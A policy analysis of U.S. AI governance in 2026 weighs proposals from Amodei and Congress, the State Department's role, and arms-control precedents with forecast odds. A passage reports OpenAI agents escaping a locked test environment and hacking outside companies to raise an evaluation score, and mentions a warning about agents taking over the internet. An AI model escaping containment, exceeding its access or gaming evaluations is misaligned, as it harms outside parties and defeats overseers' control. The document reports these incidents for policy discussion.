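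Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter but wants more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei opposes a pause and wants to keep American export controls. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

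*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center, limit how fast models' abilities grow.

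| Demand | Who is asking | Who would decide | State's formal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| International tools for pacing AI | Employees' letter | President | Negotiates any agreement |
| Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies | Amodei, SAFE AI Act | Congress, then Commerce | None known |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Congress, then Commerce | None known |
| Limits on how fast models improve | Amodei, SAFE AI Act | Congress, then Commerce | None known |
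| Common limits among companies in democracies | Amodei | Probably the antitrust authorities | Deals with the other governments |
| Safety coordination with China | Amodei | President, with the Treasury speaking for him | Must be consulted on an agreement |
| Continued export controls | Amodei | Commerce | Reviews license applications, as Defense and Energy do |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | Campaigners in Geneva | President and Pentagon | Negotiates |

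State's role comes mainly from its power over negotiations. The U.S. Code puts the secretary of state in charge of arms-control talks, and under the Case-Zablocki Act no department may conclude an international agreement without first consulting the secretary. Neither law gives State any part in deciding what American companies may build.

State also seems to be absent from the group that now handles frontier AI for President Trump, since none of the three reports cited here mentions anyone from the department. On September 29 the White House presented an executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them. Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of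 national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, is a vice chair and will build the system through which companies report incidents. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary as members.

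### Five kinds of demand, and their chances

These demands fall into five kinds: writing down what the Pentagon already does, limiting a military AI system it plans to use, holding risk-reduction talks with China, setting verified limits on training, and ratifying a treaty. The table splits training limits in two because a limit on American companies is much easier to obtain than one that also covers China.

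The percentages are judgments, because 17 past disputes are too few to calculate them from. The first column gives the chances up to January 2029, when the next president takes office. The second gives the chances over a full term under a president who wants the limit.

| Outcome | Closest past cases | By January 2029 | With a willing president | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new international text on what the Pentagon already does | Political Declaration, 2023 | 50% | 90% | Fairly high |
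| A limit on a military AI system the Pentagon plans to use | Ottawa Convention, 1997; SALT II limits, 1986 | 5% | 20% | High |
| Continuing talks with China and a working alert channel | Missile talks, 1981; arms-sales talks, 1978 | 70% | 80% | Moderate |
| A US law that lets a regulator limit training | Nuclear testing law, 1992 | 20% | 45% | Low |
| Verified training limits that also cover China | Biological weapons sites, 1993; test ban, 1995 | 5% | 15% | Low |
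| A ratified treaty limiting AI | Senate votes of 1997, 1999 and 2010 | 1% | 10% | Fairly high |

State should have little trouble getting the Pentagon to accept a text that describes what the Pentagon already does. In 1996 State negotiated rules on landmines that American smart mines already met, and in 2023 it did much the same for military AI. The next such text could be a written version of what Trump and Xi said about human control, or a non-binding result from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The main obstacle before 2029 is the White House, which has recently opposed or avoided even mild texts. The Pentagon is also revising its directive on autonomous weapons, and a looser directive would leave fewer existing limits to write down.

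The precedents are clearest for limits on weapons the Pentagon wants, and they are discouraging. The arms-control side gained something in only two of the seven disputes over weapons in war plans or about to enter service, and neither gain took away a weapon the military was determined to keep. If commanders were counting on autonomous weapons that select people as targets, the United States would probably stay out of a treaty banning them, as it stayed out of the Ottawa Convention on landmines. A sympathetic president could still sign a directive, which is why the second estimate is 20 percent, but a later president could cancel it, as Trump canceled Obama's and Biden's directives on landmines.

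The talks with China have already started, so this forecast is mostly about whether they will last. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first proposed an alert channel to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so the two countries did not have to settle their biggest dispute over AI first. The summit that followed produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). By November, Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

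An alert channel requires the Pentagon to give up almost nothing, and a president can set one up without the Senate. But the talks could end if they get in the way of something the president wants more, as Carter's talks on arms sales did. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The chance that the talks will restrict any model by January 2029 is therefore perhaps 10 percent, much lower than the chance that they will continue.

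The best precedent for a domestic limit on AI training is the 1992 law that suspended nuclear tests. Congress can pass such a limit even if the State Department stays silent and the Pentagon objects. But the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and it would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Sponsors could attach an AI law to a spending bill the president needs, as the testing law's sponsors did.

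Verified limits with China are much harder to achieve. Agencies would probably resist data center inspections as they resisted Clinton's plan for openness about biological weapons sites, and companies would worry about exposing their secrets. Even the test ban, with its simple rule and worldwide monitoring network, has not prevented a dispute over whether China conducted a nuclear test in 2020. Governments have not yet agreed on a comparable rule for training AI, and Amodei himself lists verification among the challenges.

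The employees' letter asks for research on verifying AI limits, a more modest request with a better chance of success. Research on detecting nuclear tests was one of the safeguards Clinton offered in 1995, and the government still pays for it even though the Senate rejected the test ban treaty. Research on verifying AI limits would similarly be useful whether or not limits were already in place. There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that the government will pay for a serious program by January 2029.

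A treaty has the worst odds because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Geneva talks aim to finish an instrument in 2028, so even a binding one would be very unlikely to reach the Senate before the next president takes office. The Chemical Weapons Convention and New START passed with the Pentagon's support and concessions to Republican senators. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty even though the Joint Chiefs endorsed it.

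A limit on AI training might not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The U.S. Code requires a treaty or a law for militarily significant limits on the armed forces and their weapons, but a rule for commercial models may fall outside that requirement. Even if the requirement applied, Congress could approve the limit through ordinary legislation, which in practice needs 60 votes in the Senate when opponents filibuster. Pentagon lawyers could argue that the military depends on commercial models, but that would affect who negotiates more than how many votes the president needs.

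### Is AI too different from mines and warheads?

These forecasts may well rest on the wrong comparison. The past disputes were over weapons the government owned, whereas companies own most frontier AI. The history of how the United States came to regulate aircraft or medicines might be a better guide to training limits than the history of landmines.

Private ownership helps advocates in one respect. In 1993 the nuclear laboratories wanted more tests, while in 2026 the head of a leading AI company is asking for limits on his own industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that companies may want the government to step in because each could prefer a general slowdown, but none wants to slow down alone and lose to the others. A law covering all of them would remove that fear, at least within the United States. Sam Altman, who runs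 OpenAI, also said that developers "may have to pace" their work.

Private companies are harder to compensate than the government laboratories, which gave up tests in return for computers, lasers and a large budget. A company that delays a model loses customers, and making up for that would probably take far more money. Companies can also lobby Congress in ways a government laboratory cannot. When a leading company asks for rules, opponents can say it wants to burden its competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this.

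The Pentagon's position is also different because it buys many of its AI systems from companies that sell to the public. A supplier can refuse to allow some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. This gives companies a kind of influence over military policy that no diplomat has, though it may not last, since the Pentagon can switch to a rival with fewer objections. Limits on training would also slow improvements in the systems the military buys, so the Pentagon might oppose them even if weapons aren't mentioned in them.

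The Pentagon might, however, support rules that make AI more reliable. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. Commanders would not want a weapon that behaves this way. The Pentagon already requires testing and a way to shut systems down, so officials who test weapons could be allies on both.

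Reliability gives AI safety advocates and the Pentagon only limited common ground. The Pentagon also treated landmines and cluster munitions as reliability problems, and campaigners would still want to ban an autonomous weapon that was perfectly reliable.

The slow pace of treaties and legislation mostly hurts advocates. The Senate voted on the test ban three years after Clinton signed it. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. His forecast may be too alarming, and his company has an interest in the rules he proposes. But even if the danger takes three times as long to arrive as he forecast, a treaty would probably come too late. The SAFE AI Act has a milder version of the same problem, because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump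 signed it on July 1, 2027, they would start on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before he leaves office. Emergency orders to halt a model, however, would be available almost immediately.

A president can act much faster than that. In June 2026, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. It did this without a treaty or a new law. Two months later ARI, which campaigns for AI regulation, complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria" (ARI 2026). No action in the arms-control record restricted such a valuable product so quickly. The president can lift such restrictions just as quickly, and a company that doesn't know the criteria can't tell how to meet them.

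These differences matter most for limits on companies, so the forecasts about AI training deserve little confidence in either direction. The differences matter much less for weapons the Pentagon plans to use. A drone that picks its own targets has a military service that wants it, a budget and a place in war plans, as landmines did.

### Which partners would serve advocates better?

Congress looks like the most useful partner. The arms-control side gained something in five of the six disputes in which Congress applied pressure, and Congress would have to create the Commerce regulator anyway. By mid-September 2026, though, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee,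 published six principles for AI rules, and her plan includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

How Congress writes the law may matter as much as whether it passes one. Under the MONITOR Act, as under the 1992 testing law, inaction would favor restraint, because a company could not release an advanced model until someone approved it. Inaction would favor release under another framework, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed in June. CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block one, and if it had too few staff to meet its deadline, the company could release the model without an evaluation.

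Commerce could also become the department with technical authority, as Energy was under Hazel O'Leary in 1993. But its claim is weaker, because it doesn't build or own frontier models and it also exists to promote American business. To be as persuasive as O'Leary's experts, CAISI would need people who understand the models about as well as the companies do. There are only about five frontier companies, so the institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A small, well-paid staff might be enough.

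Advocates need allies inside the Pentagon to win any limit on weapons, because no lasting arms-control gain is known to have come over the joint objections of the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs. They should look for officials who would have to use a system that might fail, or answer for its failure, because those officials have their own reasons to want limits. But a junior ally is in a weak position, as Timothy Connolly's dismissal over landmines showed.

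Going directly to the president is tempting because it could work in days. Advocates can seek influence through the Super Intelligence Force until about February 12, 2027, when its 120 days run out. Trump said it would consult public interest groups and religious organizations as well as companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the force has asked the president's science advisers for a report covering "model control and accountability". It has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

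The campaign against landmines relied on this approach and failed even with a sympathetic president. AI safety advocates have a less sympathetic one. He has called his accord with the companies "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. Advocates should use the access they have to get written commitments, then ask Congress to make those commitments law.

For the current demands, it would make sense for advocates to approach Congress first and treat Commerce's testing center as the place to build expertise. The task force deserves attention while it is open. Advocates who mainly want to restrict weapons should put the Pentagon ahead of Commerce.

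### Why State is still worth the trouble

State still matters to AI safety advocates. Amodei's plan depends on other democracies adopting common standards and China accepting some limits, and neither Commerce nor Congress has embassies to arrange that. State persuaded 53 other governments to endorse the Political Declaration, which shows a useful skill even though the Declaration required little of the Pentagon.

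State will also influence the wording of many agreements, including some that other departments start. In 1966 a change of a few words saved the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agreement may depend on similar details of wording, such as whether "human control" means approving each strike or only switching the weapon on. A diplomat who understands the difference could preserve a limit that a hurried colleague would concede.

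The Treasury leads the China talks now, but that could change with the next president or even the next Treasury secretary. State's new bureau for emerging threats covers AI and will probably still have people working on it then. Advocates can help them now with model clauses on inspection, definitions that engineers can apply, and the names of experts who could join a delegation. This takes few resources and doesn't require State to win an argument with the Pentagon.

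The State Department is unlikely to start a dispute with the Pentagon over AI on advocates' behalf. It sided with the Pentagon on nuclear tests in 1993 and reportedly opposed it only in 1995, after promising other governments a test ban. Its diplomats are more likely to resist the Pentagon over AI once they have made a commitment to other governments, so even a modest early one could make State a better ally later.
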